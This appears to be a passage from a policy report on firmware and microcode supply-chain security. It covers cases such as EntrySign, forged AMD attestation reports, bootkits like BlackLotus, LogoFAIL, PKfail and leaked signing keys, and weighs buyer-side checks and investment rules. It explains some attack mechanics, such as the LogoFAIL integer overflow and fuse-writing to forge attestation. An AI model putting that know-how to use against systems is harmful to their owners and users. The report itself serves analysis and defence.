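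Google's first advisory, in February 2025, covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 in April and rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine itself, not just inside a virtual machine running on it. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), the altered microcode can corrupt the execution of instructions, expose privileged data and compromise system management mode, a processor mode that firmware uses and the operating system cannot see. TechSpot notes that a restart clears the altered microcode.

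AMD sent computer makers a fix less than three months after Google reported the problem. The fix comes in new system firmware, so Ubuntu was still telling administrators in April 2026 that an operating system update alone was not enough.

### When the administrator is the threat

An administrator's ability to load false microcode matters for confidential computing, a service that cloud companies sell. It is mostly unimportant on an office computer, where the administrator can already read every file and install any program.

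In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company cannot read it. Before handing over any secrets, the customer requests an attestation report from the processor, a signed statement of which firmware and microcode versions it is running. This arrangement is meant to keep out the cloud company's administrators, who have the access that EntrySign requires. AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could defeat the protection. In an advisory quoted by Solar Designer, Google told customers to check the attestation report to confirm that their provider had installed the fix.

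On one generation of chips, an attacker can forge that report. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) studied Milan, the first AMD server processors with the current version of the protection. They assumed an attacker who controls the server's software and can reinstall old firmware, as a dishonest cloud company could. In 2021, AMD had acknowledged a flaw in how the Secure Processor loads firmware but published no details. Shen and Qin worked out the details and used the flaw to run their own code on the Secure Processor.

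They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the chip's most sensitive fuses, which store permanent data, but not from writing to them. This let them burn the fingerprint of their own public key into the chip, which from then on accepted firmware they had signed. With that firmware they could extract the secret behind the attestation reports and produce a valid report for any version.

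Shen and Qin in effect became the signing authority for an AMD processor without buying anything from AMD except the chip. They had this power over that chip only, and an attacker who wanted to do the same to another would need control of the server it sits in. AMD's own key works on every chip of a given type, and customers willingly install code signed with it.

### Malware that starts before Windows

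System firmware runs before the operating system and its antivirus software, and can tamper with both as they load. Attackers have exploited this with malware such as LoJax, which the security company ESET described in 2018, and MoonBounce, which the Russian company Kaspersky described in 2022. Both sat in the motherboard's flash chip, where they could survive replacing the hard disk and reinstalling Windows.

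Kaspersky found another such implant, CosmicStrand, in firmware for Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards. It attributed the malware to an unknown Chinese-speaking group but could not determine how the firmware was infected, according to Security Affairs' *CosmicStrand, a new sophisticated UEFI firmware rootkit linked to China*. A break-in, a tampered delivery or a dishonest supplier could each explain the infection.

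BlackLotus, which criminals began advertising in late 2022, attacks the next stage of start-up, the program that loads Windows. It exploits a flaw in old versions of that program, which Secure Boot accepts because Microsoft signed them. Once the flawed program is running, the malware uses it to register the attacker's own key, so later malicious programs also pass the signature check. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but a machine keeps accepting the old program until somebody adds that program's certificate to the deny list.

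Many organisations never took that step. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* describes BlackX, a close relative of BlackLotus that uses the same flaw. BlackX turned up at diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. The certificate behind the old programs expired on 19 October 2026, but machines do not reject a program just because its certificate has expired.

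The attackers had administrator rights before they installed BlackX. Microsoft said that intruders used BlackLotus to stay on a machine and avoid detection, and that it was not "an initial access vector". They also didn't need Microsoft's signing key, because they could use a faulty program that Microsoft had signed in the past. Many such programs exist. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* identified 11 more vulnerable boot loaders that Microsoft had signed.

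Attackers can exploit some flaws without prior access to the machine. *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers* (Baran, 2026) describes one in the code that lets a computer start up over a network. A remote attacker can use it to run programs before the operating system loads. The faulty code is part of EDK II, an open-source base for system firmware that most server makers use, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

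AI is making such flaws easier to find. In December, The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that models at the two companies had independently discovered a critical flaw that can defeat Secure Boot. For now, this probably makes buying a firmware company a less attractive way into other people's machines, since breaking in is getting easier. In the longer run, if makers use the same models to remove most of the flaws, buying one may become more attractive, because a signing key will be one of the few ways left to get in.

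### Keeping a server from starting

A baseboard management controller can switch a server off and replace its firmware, so whoever takes over the controller can disable the server. In March 2025 the firmware company AMI disclosed that its widely used controller software, MegaRAC, had a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that lets an attacker skip the login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. On 25 June CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using.

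The security company Eclypsium found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for an earlier login flaw. It thinks this may be the first flaw in a management controller to enter the catalogue. In 2019, its researchers had also shown that someone could rent a cloud server, install malicious firmware in its management controller and leave it there for the next customer.

Eclypsium projects that, in the worst case, an attacker who takes over one controller could send commands to all the others on the same management network and make every server restart over and over. The servers might then stay down until staff set them up again, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploited, CISA warns*. CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw, but not that they had shut anything down.

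A microcode patch is a poor tool for lasting sabotage because turning the power off erases it. It can still switch processor features on and off while the machine is running, as researchers showed on older AMD chips in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020). To make the effect last, an attacker would have to put the patch into the system firmware, which reloads it at every start, or corrupt the firmware itself. The maker could reach far more machines through its normal updates, as FTDI did with its 2014 driver.

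The table sets out what an attacker would need for each purpose.

| Purpose | Source code | Signing key | Update channel | What a flaw can replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change what a processor computes | Helpful; Koppe and colleagues did without it | Needed if the signature check works | Needed to reach machines the attacker cannot already administer | The key, as in EntrySign, but not administrator rights |
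| Hide below the operating system | Not needed | Not needed while machines accept old, faulty programs | Not needed after a break-in | The key, as in BlackLotus and BlackX |
| Disable a machine | Not needed | Not needed if the attacker controls the management controller | Needed to reach a maker's customers all at once | The login, as in MegaRAC |

Every attack in the table needed only an ordinary flaw, and none required the source code. On this evidence, screening the buyers of firmware companies would have prevented few, if any, of these attacks.

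That is a serious objection to the security argument for investment rules, but the published cases may reflect which attacks people detect more than which attacks are possible. Attackers who cannot get a signing key have to use flaws, and security companies are good at finding the traces of such attacks, but an attack by the key's owner would look like a routine update.

### Keenadu and the valid signature

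A case from February 2026 comes closer to what a dishonest owner could do. Kaspersky found a backdoor called Keenadu in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. The Hacker News (2026) reported that all the infected firmware files carried valid digital signatures and that, in several instances, the infected firmware arrived as an official update. Infected firmware for one model, the Alldocube iPlay 50 mini Pro, dated back to August 2023. By February 2026 Kaspersky had detected more than 13,000 infected devices, with the most in Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands.

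According to Sophos, Kaspersky concluded that the attackers added the backdoor while the firmware was being built, in a component made to look like code from the chip maker MediaTek. They did not break into an update server. The normal process then signed the backdoor and delivered it with the rest of the firmware. InCyber reports that Kaspersky said the suppliers may not have known about the backdoor.

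Android firmware includes the operating system, and Keenadu sat in a part of it that every app uses. Microcode is deeper in the machine, but the route into it would be much the same. Anyone who can add a component before the code is signed can get it signed without holding the key, and doesn't have to break into customers' devices. Investment screening covers an owner who might do this, but not a contractor, a bribed employee or an outsider who has hacked the developers.

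### Looking for a deliberate backdoor in microcode

Koppe and colleagues, the Goldmont researchers and Google's team all ran microcode they had written themselves, and none reported a backdoor installed by a manufacturer. Koppe and colleagues cite a news report in which AMD denied building one for the US National Security Agency. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Christopher Domas that uses the phrase "hardware backdoors" about x86 processors. Domas's paper concerns a hidden mode in the hardware design of some older chips from VIA, a smaller manufacturer, not a malicious microcode update.

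A good backdoor would be very hard to find. The division trojan, for example, responds to only one pair of 32-bit numbers. There are about 18 billion billion such pairs, so a tester checking a billion a second would need more than 500 years to get through them all. Linux developers caught the Zen 5 fault because RDSEED went wrong so often, but a backdoor that works on one pair of numbers would never show up that way.

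Reading the microcode would be quicker than testing it, but makers encrypt their patches, and Koppe and colleagues point out that even experts cannot examine them. Testing the hardware is not much easier. In *COVERT* (2026), Hasan, Paria and colleagues explain that most methods for finding malicious circuits need either the chip's design or a sample known to be clean, and that someone who buys processors on the open market has neither. They had a language model write programs to provoke rare events inside a processor. On two open-source designs that stood in for commercial chips, the programs set off more than 80 per cent of the rarest events. That is a good result, but a rare event is much easier to trigger than one particular pair of numbers. Progress has been slow for ordinary software too, where *ROSA* (2025) reports more than seven years without a significant advance in automated backdoor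 detection.

Because backdoors are hard to detect, the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists. But a government that relied on this difficulty alone could justify almost any restriction, since the lack of a documented case is not evidence that a backdoor exists.

A manufacturer also has strong reasons not to issue a malicious patch. The patch would carry its signature, anyone could keep a copy of the file, and the company would probably lose its customers if somebody later decrypted it. The danger is more plausible if the manufacturer's owner answers to a government and might accept that loss once, for example at the start of a war. Nobody can usefully estimate how likely this is, but it is a reason to look closely at a few buyers of such companies without suspecting all of them.

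### Buying the company and copying the code

A company that bought a processor maker outright could sign patches and send them through the channel customers expect, without needing a flaw or a stolen password. Its access would also last, whereas AMD could fix EntrySign with an update. Someone who receives only a copy of the source code gets neither the signing key nor the channel. They can search the code for flaws, but the researchers described above found flaws without it, and the source code of EDK II is public anyway.

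The security argument is therefore much stronger for investment rules than for export controls on code. A foreign customer who obtains firmware source code under an export licence may learn valuable design secrets, but cannot change what other people's processors do without the signing key, so exporting the key would be far more dangerous.

Even among investments, the argument is strong only for some companies. A small firmware developer often sends its code to a chip or board maker, which signs it. A hostile owner of the developer would not get the signing key, but could slip malicious code into what the maker signs, much as happened with Keenadu. The maker might catch the malicious code if it receives the source code and reads it carefully. If the developer also signs and distributes updates on the maker's behalf, the maker loses that chance to catch it.

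Schedule 6 probably covers companies that provide such services, but its thresholds fit the argument less well. An investor with 30 per cent of the shares must report the purchase but usually cannot order anyone to sign a patch, while a contractor who runs the signing system can do real damage without owning any shares.

Officials who review a purchase should ask who can use the signing key and whether anyone could copy it. Manufacturers usually keep such keys in secure devices designed never to release them. If a new owner copied one anyway, chips already sold would go on accepting that owner's patches even after a forced sale like FTDI's, because chips that check signatures typically hold a permanent fingerprint of the matching public key.

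## How much of the supply-chain risk can buyers check for themselves?

A company that buys a thousand laptops often doesn't know who wrote their firmware. The laptop brand may have licensed it from a specialist that also supplies competing brands, so one mistake, leaked key or hostile owner at the specialist can affect machines from all of them. This is the supply-chain argument for controlling low-level code, and it is weaker if buyers can protect themselves.

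Buyers can check quite a lot of the risk themselves. Researchers have found serious flaws and misused keys in finished firmware without seeing its source code. But such checks are much better at finding mistakes than deliberate backdoors, and a buyer who finds a problem usually needs the supplier to fix it.

### Three firmware companies and many brands

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Assessment of the Critical Supply* (2022), written with the Department of Homeland Security, divides the firmware supply chain into four groups. Intel, AMD and the open-source project TianoCore provide reference code. Three independent companies, AMI and Phoenix in the United States and Insyde in Taiwan, turn this code into commercial products. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and brands such as Dell, HP and Lenovo, then adapt the firmware to each model.

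The assessment found that brands may know little about their suppliers' security and may be unable to enforce standards on subcontractors. If a brand changes the code after delivery, it can be unclear who is responsible for the result and who should send out updates. If the brand later hires a different developer, older models may get no updates. Customers often can't tell which version is the latest and have to rely on the vendor to tell them.

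Sugden (2024) writes in *The Missing Middle*, a memo for the Washington research institute FDD, that firmware contracts often don't specify who is responsible for later repairs, while software contracts usually do. Many manufacturers make the repairs anyway.

The assessment is less convincing about how people write firmware. It claims developers have no ready-made libraries and must start from scratch, but it also describes brands licensing a codebase from a firmware company. If every team started from scratch, one flaw would rarely spread to many brands.

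Good measures of the industry's concentration are hard to find. Alex Matrosov, head of the firmware security company Binarly, estimated in 2023 that 95 per cent of devices use UEFI firmware from AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, according to SC Media. More than 60 per cent of data-centre and cloud servers use AMI's firmware, according to Pulse 2.0's business news item *AMI*, though that is probably the company's own figure. Sugden writes that eight Taiwanese contract manufacturers produce about 94 per cent of outsourced firmware, but his source is a report on servers, so the figure may describe who builds servers rather than who writes their firmware. Most of the chips that run server management firmware also come from one company, Taiwan's Aspeed, DIGITIMES reported in March 2026.

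These figures measure different things and none is very reliable, but they all suggest that a buyer who switches brands may well end up with firmware from the same supplier.

### Two firmware businesses change hands

Both American firmware companies were involved in sales in 2026. Lenovo paid about $50 million in cash for Phoenix Technologies EMEA Limited on 27 April, according to *联想集团吞下老牌BIOS厂商*, a Chinese news report on Lenovo's accounts (Liu, 2026).

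Lenovo and Phoenix Technologies describe their deal differently. Lenovo announced that it had acquired Phoenix's firmware business, with its intellectual property and expertise. Phoenix announced that it had sold "a part of its business", the firmware technology and some of the engineers behind Lenovo's ThinkPad laptops, and that its other customers would stay with Phoenix.

Lenovo's purchase of the Phoenix team that writes ThinkPad firmware changes fairly little for ThinkPad owners, because Lenovo already chose that firmware. Phoenix's other customers have more reason to ask what Lenovo bought. If the deal included code that their machines also run, Lenovo can now study that code for flaws, although it would not automatically gain those customers' signing keys. Lenovo mentioned only "customary closing conditions", which may or may not have included a government review. A screening rule with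 a high minimum price would not have covered the deal, even though Phoenix says its firmware has been installed nearly a billion times since 1979.

The sale of AMI was much larger. Lattice Semiconductor, an American maker of programmable chips, agreed in May to buy the company from THL Partners for $1.65 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Lattice. AMI (2026) announced on 27 July that the deal was complete.

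Lattice is American, so its purchase of AMI does not raise the foreign-control concerns that CFIUS examines, but customers still have a commercial reason for concern. AMI's firmware has to support chips from many manufacturers, including Lattice's competitors, and both companies promised to remain neutral. Server makers also use Lattice chips as roots of trust, so one company can now supply both a server's firmware and the chip that checks it, which is awkward for customers who wanted two independent suppliers.

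### LogoFAIL and the very wide picture

In December 2023 Binarly showed that an attacker could take over a computer through the logo it displays while starting. System firmware contains parsers, small programs that decode image formats such as BMP, PNG and JPEG. Some makers let owners replace the logo with their own picture, and an attacker with administrator rights can do the same.

Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* describes a flaw in AMI's PNG parser. Before decoding an image, the parser calculates how much memory it needs, and part of that calculation doubles the image's width. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. If an attacker's file gives a width of 2,147,484,160 pixels, the doubled width should be 4,294,968,320, but the stored number wraps round past zero to 1,024. The firmware then sets aside far too little memory, and the attacker's image data can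 overwrite whatever the firmware keeps in neighbouring memory.

Binarly built a working attack on this flaw and used it to run its own code during start-up on a machine with both Secure Boot and Intel Boot Guard switched on. Boot Guard checks system firmware against a fingerprint fixed in the hardware. Neither protection stopped the attack, because the firmware was genuine and the attacker had changed only a picture.

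Binarly's researchers found the flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. They ran the parsers in an emulator and saw the first crashes within seconds. Some parsers crashed on valid pictures from the internet. The researchers found 29 different crashes and judged 15 exploitable. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix each had at least one exploitable flaw, and hundreds of models from nine manufacturers contained a vulnerable parser.

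The risk from shared code varied by brand. Dell's machines contained vulnerable parsers, but many of the machines were not directly exploitable because Dell did not let owners change the logo and Boot Guard protected the original from tampering.

Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) notes that two researchers had attacked a BMP parser in UEFI reference code in 2009, so the suppliers had plenty of warning. Binarly concluded from the number of crashes that neither the firmware companies nor the brands had ever tested the image parsers. The only one without a bug was Insyde's PNG parser, which came from an open-source project. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that widely used public code gets more testing.

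A large buyer could have paid for the same tests and found the same flaws, but could not have fixed them. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists separate vulnerability numbers for AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. Each company had to fix its own code, and each brand then had to add the fix to the firmware for its own models.

### PKfail and the keys marked "DO NOT TRUST"

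PKfail resulted from careless handling of keys rather than a programming error. Whoever holds Secure Boot's master key, the Platform Key, can change the lists of keys and programs that a machine accepts. Firmware companies put a test key in their sample code and expect each manufacturer to replace it with its own. Many manufacturers never did, even though the certificates for AMI's test keys carried the words "DO NOT TRUST".

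Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports a scan of tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10 per cent contained an untrusted Platform Key, as did 8 per cent of those from the last four years. Binarly identified 22 untrusted keys. They affected almost 900 devices, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

A test key is most dangerous once an outsider has its private half. Someone who apparently worked for a contract manufacturer published the private half of one AMI test key on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file protected only by a four-character password. An attacker with access to an affected machine could use the key to make Secure Boot accept malicious code.

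Binarly also offered a free online checker. By September 2024 people had uploaded 10,095 different firmware images, of which 791, or 7.8 per cent, contained an untrusted key. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) gives the rate as 8.5 per cent because it divides the affected images by the safe ones. The uploads were not a random sample, since owners with reason to worry were probably more likely to use the checker, but the share is close to the 8 per cent Binarly found in recent firmware. The leaked AMI key was the most common, appearing in 230 images. Pagani also found untrusted keys in firmware for medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

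PKfail is probably the best argument for letting buyers inspect firmware. The test key is in the firmware file, anyone with the right tool can look for it, and its label often identifies it. Publicity also seems to have worked. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports no affected devices among those released in 2025, as of early May. According to CERT/CC, Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test keys, so some owners could fix the problem without waiting for the manufacturer.

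Leaked Boot Guard keys are much harder to replace, because makers burn the key's fingerprint into the hardware, where they cannot easily change it. In 2022 a leak of Lenovo, Insyde and Intel code exposed five Boot Guard private keys. In 2023 a ransomware gang published four more that it had stolen from the computer maker MSI, which affected 116 devices. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025. A buyer can discover such a key but may have to replace the machine to get rid of it.

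Manufacturers also have to decide how many keys to use. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware between 2021 and 2024, but only six in Acer's. Six keys are easier to guard, but a leak of any one would affect more machines.

### Does the source code match the product?

Britain made an unusually serious attempt to inspect a supplier's products instead of trusting the supplier. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where security-cleared staff could examine the source code of the network equipment the company sold to British operators. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw it.

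Source-code review is useful only if the equipment runs a program compiled from that source. Reviewers can test this by compiling the code themselves and comparing the result with the file the manufacturer ships. If the build is reproducible, the two files match byte for byte, apart from the signature. But compilers may insert dates and folder names, and a slightly different version of a tool can change the output, so a manufacturer has to plan its build process for such comparisons.

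In 2018, more than seven years after Huawei's UK evaluation centre opened, the centre's oversight board reported on an attempt to match source code to shipped software for four products. The work exposed faults in Huawei's build process. Until Huawei corrected them, the board could not be confident that the code the centre's reviewers had read was the code running in British networks.

In its 2019 report, the board described mobile base station software that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, an encryption library. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Poor engineering was enough to explain them, but it also made interference harder to rule out. Huawei later managed to match the code for some products.

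The centre found real problems, many of which a buyer without access to the source code would have missed. But in July 2020, after tighter US export controls threatened Huawei's supply of chips, British ministers announced a ban on new purchases of its 5G equipment, effective at the end of that year. Officials doubted that they could vouch for products that Huawei would have to redesign around other chips, since reviewing one design reveals little about its replacement.

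Few customers could demand a review centre like the one in Banbury, and suppliers have good reason to refuse, because a reviewer who looks for flaws in source code learns where they are. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), written with the NSA and two American defence bodies, notes that Russia has demanded software details in exchange for access to its market, and describes this as one way for a rival state to gain an advantage. Widespread source review would spread the same knowledge that investment and export rules are meant to keep from foreign buyers.

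### Component lists and spare copies

A component list, or software bill of materials, names the parts of a program and their versions. It is much easier to provide than access to source code. When somebody finds a flaw in OpenSSL, for example, a buyer can search the lists to see which of its machines contain the faulty version.

Checking a component list only works if the flaw is known and the list is complete. The LogoFAIL flaws were in parsers that the firmware companies had written or adapted, so a list could have helped owners find affected machines only after Binarly announced the flaws. A list would not normally have revealed PKfail, because most component lists do not include keys. CISA and its co-authors judge that component lists, monitoring and developers' statements about their working practices have some value, but give too little assurance for critical infrastructure and national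 security. They add that vendors often describe components vaguely or leave them out.

Buyers can also ask for machines that recover from an attack. NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, call for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and restoring a good copy. Sugden gives the example of satellite modems across Europe that could not recover after Russian attackers wiped their storage on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He says 30,000 modems stopped working and had to be replaced. CISA and its co-authors add that 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe malfunctioned. A modem that kept a protected spare copy of its firmware might have needed only a restart.

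The spare copy has to be out of the attacker's reach. Sugden describes malware on SonicWall security appliances that checked for an incoming update every ten seconds and copied itself into the new files, so installing a clean update was not enough to remove it.

NIST published the guidelines in 2018, and compliance is voluntary. Sugden objects that they do not tell manufacturers how quickly to issue updates and do not recommend component lists. He wants the US government to require compliance when it buys technology for critical infrastructure. That would help against attackers who damage or replace firmware, but not against a dishonest manufacturer, because the machine would accept and restore any version the manufacturer had signed, including a malicious one.

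### Asking a machine which firmware it is running

Remote attestation, which customers of confidential computing use to check a cloud server, also lets a buyer check its own machines without opening them. Each stage of start-up computes a hash of the next stage's code and records it in a security chip. The chip signs a report of these hashes, and the buyer's server compares them with a list of expected values. An unexpected hash may mean somebody has altered the firmware or the machine has missed an update. A developer's attestation, by contrast, is a written statement about how the company works.

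The buyer needs a reliable list of expected hashes, which usually comes from the manufacturer. In a LogoFAIL attack, the firmware files remain genuine, and Binarly explains that the usual measurements happen before the malicious image does its damage, so the report could look normal. An attacker may also be able to forge the report itself, as Shen and Qin did on one generation of AMD server chips.

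The table compares how well these methods would work against LogoFAIL, PKfail and a backdoor like Keenadu, which attackers added to tablet firmware before it went through the normal signing process.

| Check | LogoFAIL | PKfail | Backdoor added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Could find the flaws | Could find the test key | Only if the backdoor is in the code under review |
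| Reproducible build | No help | No help | Strong, if the backdoor is missing from the reviewed source |
| Component list | Useful once people know of the flaw | Little help | Unlikely to show it |
| Tests on compiled firmware | Found the flaws | Found the keys | Weak against a secret trigger |
| Recovery under SP 800-193 | Restores the flawed version | Leaves the test key in place | Restores the backdoor |
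| Remote attestation | Shows which machines lack the fix | Can show the key, if the buyer looks for it | Shows that the maker's version is running |

Reproducible builds stand out in the last column. If several independent parties compile the published source and all get a file that differs from the manufacturer's, someone has to explain the difference. To avoid detection this way, an attacker would have to hide the backdoor in the source code, where reviewers might notice it. The Huawei case shows how much work reproducing a build can take when the manufacturer has not prepared for it.

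### Can AI read the firmware for the buyer?

Binarly had to extend its own analysis tools to sort through the LogoFAIL crashes, and few buyers have staff who could do that. AI models could make the work much cheaper. They can already find serious faults in start-up code that people had missed for years, such as the 18-year-old UEFI flaw that models at Google and Anthropic discovered. A model that can follow compiled code well would help buyers even more, because they rarely have the source code.

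CISA and its co-authors call for large public investment in tools of roughly this kind. They argue that manufacturers now produce software much faster than anyone can understand it. They want the operators of critical systems to be able to find out what a program could do under any conditions, including an attack.

Cheaper analysis would mainly help buyers find accidental flaws. They still couldn't use a model to analyze encrypted microcode patches without the key, and a well-hidden trigger could go undetected, as it does in other tests. Attackers can use the same models on the same files, so a buyer who finds a flaw first still depends on the manufacturer to repair it quickly.

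### Open firmware and open roots of trust

Buyers can inspect open firmware without the supplier's permission. Anyone can read coreboot, for example, compile it and pay a programmer to correct it. But on many recent Intel machines, coreboot relies on a closed Intel program to prepare the main memory, and Intel's Boot Guard can stop the owner from installing modified firmware.

Two projects apply the same idea to the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. Outsiders can examine the hardware design and firmware of both, so they might catch a mistake like the published example key behind EntrySign before millions of chips contain it.

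Even when a chip's design is open, a buyer cannot easily look inside the finished chip to check that the factory followed it. The manufacturer still decides which keys the chip accepts. Publishing code also does not ensure that anyone reads it carefully. EDK II is public, yet its network start-up code contained the critical flaw that exposed servers from most makers in 2026.

Open firmware would help customers most if they lost a supplier. If a firmware company closes or a hostile buyer takes it over, customers who have the source code and control their own signing keys can hire someone else to maintain the firmware, which they couldn't do with only a signed file.

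### What European law now requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act moves some of this work from buyers to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of most connected products sold in the EU have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market.

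Under the Act, the company that sells a laptop under its own name is normally the manufacturer, even if AMI or Insyde wrote the firmware. This removes some of the confusion that the U.S. Department of Commerce described, because customers no longer have to work out which supplier should warn them.

The reporting duty would not have covered LogoFAIL when Binarly announced it, because Binarly listed no known attacks that used the flaws. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle flaws throughout a support period, generally at least five years, and keep a list of at least the product's main components. They need not publish the list. In December 2026, European buyers are entitled to warnings about attacks, but the Act does not yet require manufacturers to keep supplying security updates.

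### Signatures for a machine that lasts fifteen years

Nearly all these protections rely on digital signatures, and most firmware signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one in either system. The computer's owner could then sign malicious firmware in the manufacturer's name without buying the company or stealing anything from it.

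Firmware needs quantum-resistant signatures earlier than most software, which can switch to a new method through an update. The code that makes a computer's first signature check is often in read-only memory, which no update can change. If that code supports only an old method, a control system or server sold today may still rely on it when quantum computers become powerful enough to forge its signatures.

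Under a timetable the NSA set in 2022, suppliers of American national security systems were to start moving software and firmware signatures to quantum-resistant methods at once, support and prefer those methods by 2025, and use nothing else by 2030. For firmware, the NSA recommended two schemes, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on hash functions. Each private key contains a limited number of one-time keys. If a manufacturer uses one of them twice, for example after restoring its signing system from a backup, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. Careful key management therefore matters more with these schemes, and PKfail suggests that much of the industry does not do it well.

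Conventional cryptography may also need replacing sooner than the timetable assumed. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so buyers cannot tell from the statement whether firmware signatures are affected. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which Secure Boot commonly uses. Some other firmware checks, however, use elliptic curves.

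Before ordering a machine, a buyer can ask which signature scheme its first start-up check uses, whether that check also accepts a quantum-resistant signature, and who can replace the key if it leaks. The buyer can't test whether someone has secretly found a way to break the scheme.

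## Can this code be used to restrict chips after they are sold?

If a chip accepts only code signed by its maker, the maker keeps some control over it after the sale. The maker can slow the chip down for certain work, turn off a feature or check roughly where the chip is. Owners can often quickly remove a limit set in a driver, but a limit built into the silicon may last as long as the chip.

The US Congress is close to passing a law that would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips, possibly through firmware. The law would not require a way to switch the chips off, although much of the debate about it concerns such a feature.

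### Fuses, firmware and drivers

The most lasting method uses fuses, which are tiny links in the circuit that a strong current permanently changes. If one of a processor's eight cores is faulty, the factory can blow fuses to disable it and one other core, then sell the chip as a six-core model. If a fuse disables a core directly, software cannot turn it back on. But some fuses only store a setting that the firmware enforces, so anyone who can replace the firmware can make the chip ignore that setting.

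A limit in signed firmware leaves the circuits intact, so the maker can lift it later and may charge for doing so. In 2023 Intel began selling some server processors with extra circuits that stay off until the customer buys a licence, a signed file that the processor checks. Export law would probably treat such a file as a software key. To remove a firmware limit without the maker's help, an owner needs the signing key, a flaw in the signature check or an older version that lacks the limit. Makers can block older versions by recording a minimum version number in fuses.

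Limits are easiest to add and remove in drivers. The owner decides which version to install, and can usually keep an old driver that the maker signed before adding the limit.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021 people were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid users for doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 card would detect these calculations and do them at about half speed. To keep owners from getting around the limit by swapping the driver, Nvidia tied it to a check between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip.

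Nvidia itself removed the limit by mistake within three weeks of the card's launch. In March it released a test driver for developers that still contained internal development code, which switched off the limit on some machines. The driver was genuine, so it passed the signature check. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it, and it kept working with the cards they owned. In May Nvidia began shipping RTX 3060 cards that required a newer driver and so could not use the withdrawn one, but it had no comparable remedy for the cards it had already sold.

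Nvidia also extended the limit to new cards of three higher-priced models. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon removed the limit from its drivers.

The limit was therefore a temporary nuisance to miners, which may have been enough for a company trying to get through a shortage. A government trying to keep a rival from training powerful AI models would need a restriction that lasted much longer.

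### What the thieves took in 2022

In February 2022 an extortion gang called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have copied a terabyte of data. Its demands included removing the mining limit from every RTX 30 series card. Nvidia kept the limit, though it confirmed that the gang had taken employees' login details and company information.

The gang published source code and two certificates that Nvidia had once used to sign Windows software, with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Criminals were soon using the certificates to sign malware as if it came from Nvidia.

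Windows uses these certificates to identify who made a driver. Installing new firmware on a graphics chip requires a different key, and there was no public evidence that this key had also leaked.

Someone with only the source code could learn how a limit in firmware recognises the work it should slow down, but the maker could respond by changing the code. Anyone with the firmware key could sign a version without the limit, and the maker might be able to fix that only in new chips, as with the leaked Boot Guard keys. A gang of young extortionists has already targeted a limit on mining, and a limit that kept a whole country from using AI chips would attract far more capable thieves.

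### FTDI and the counterfeit chips

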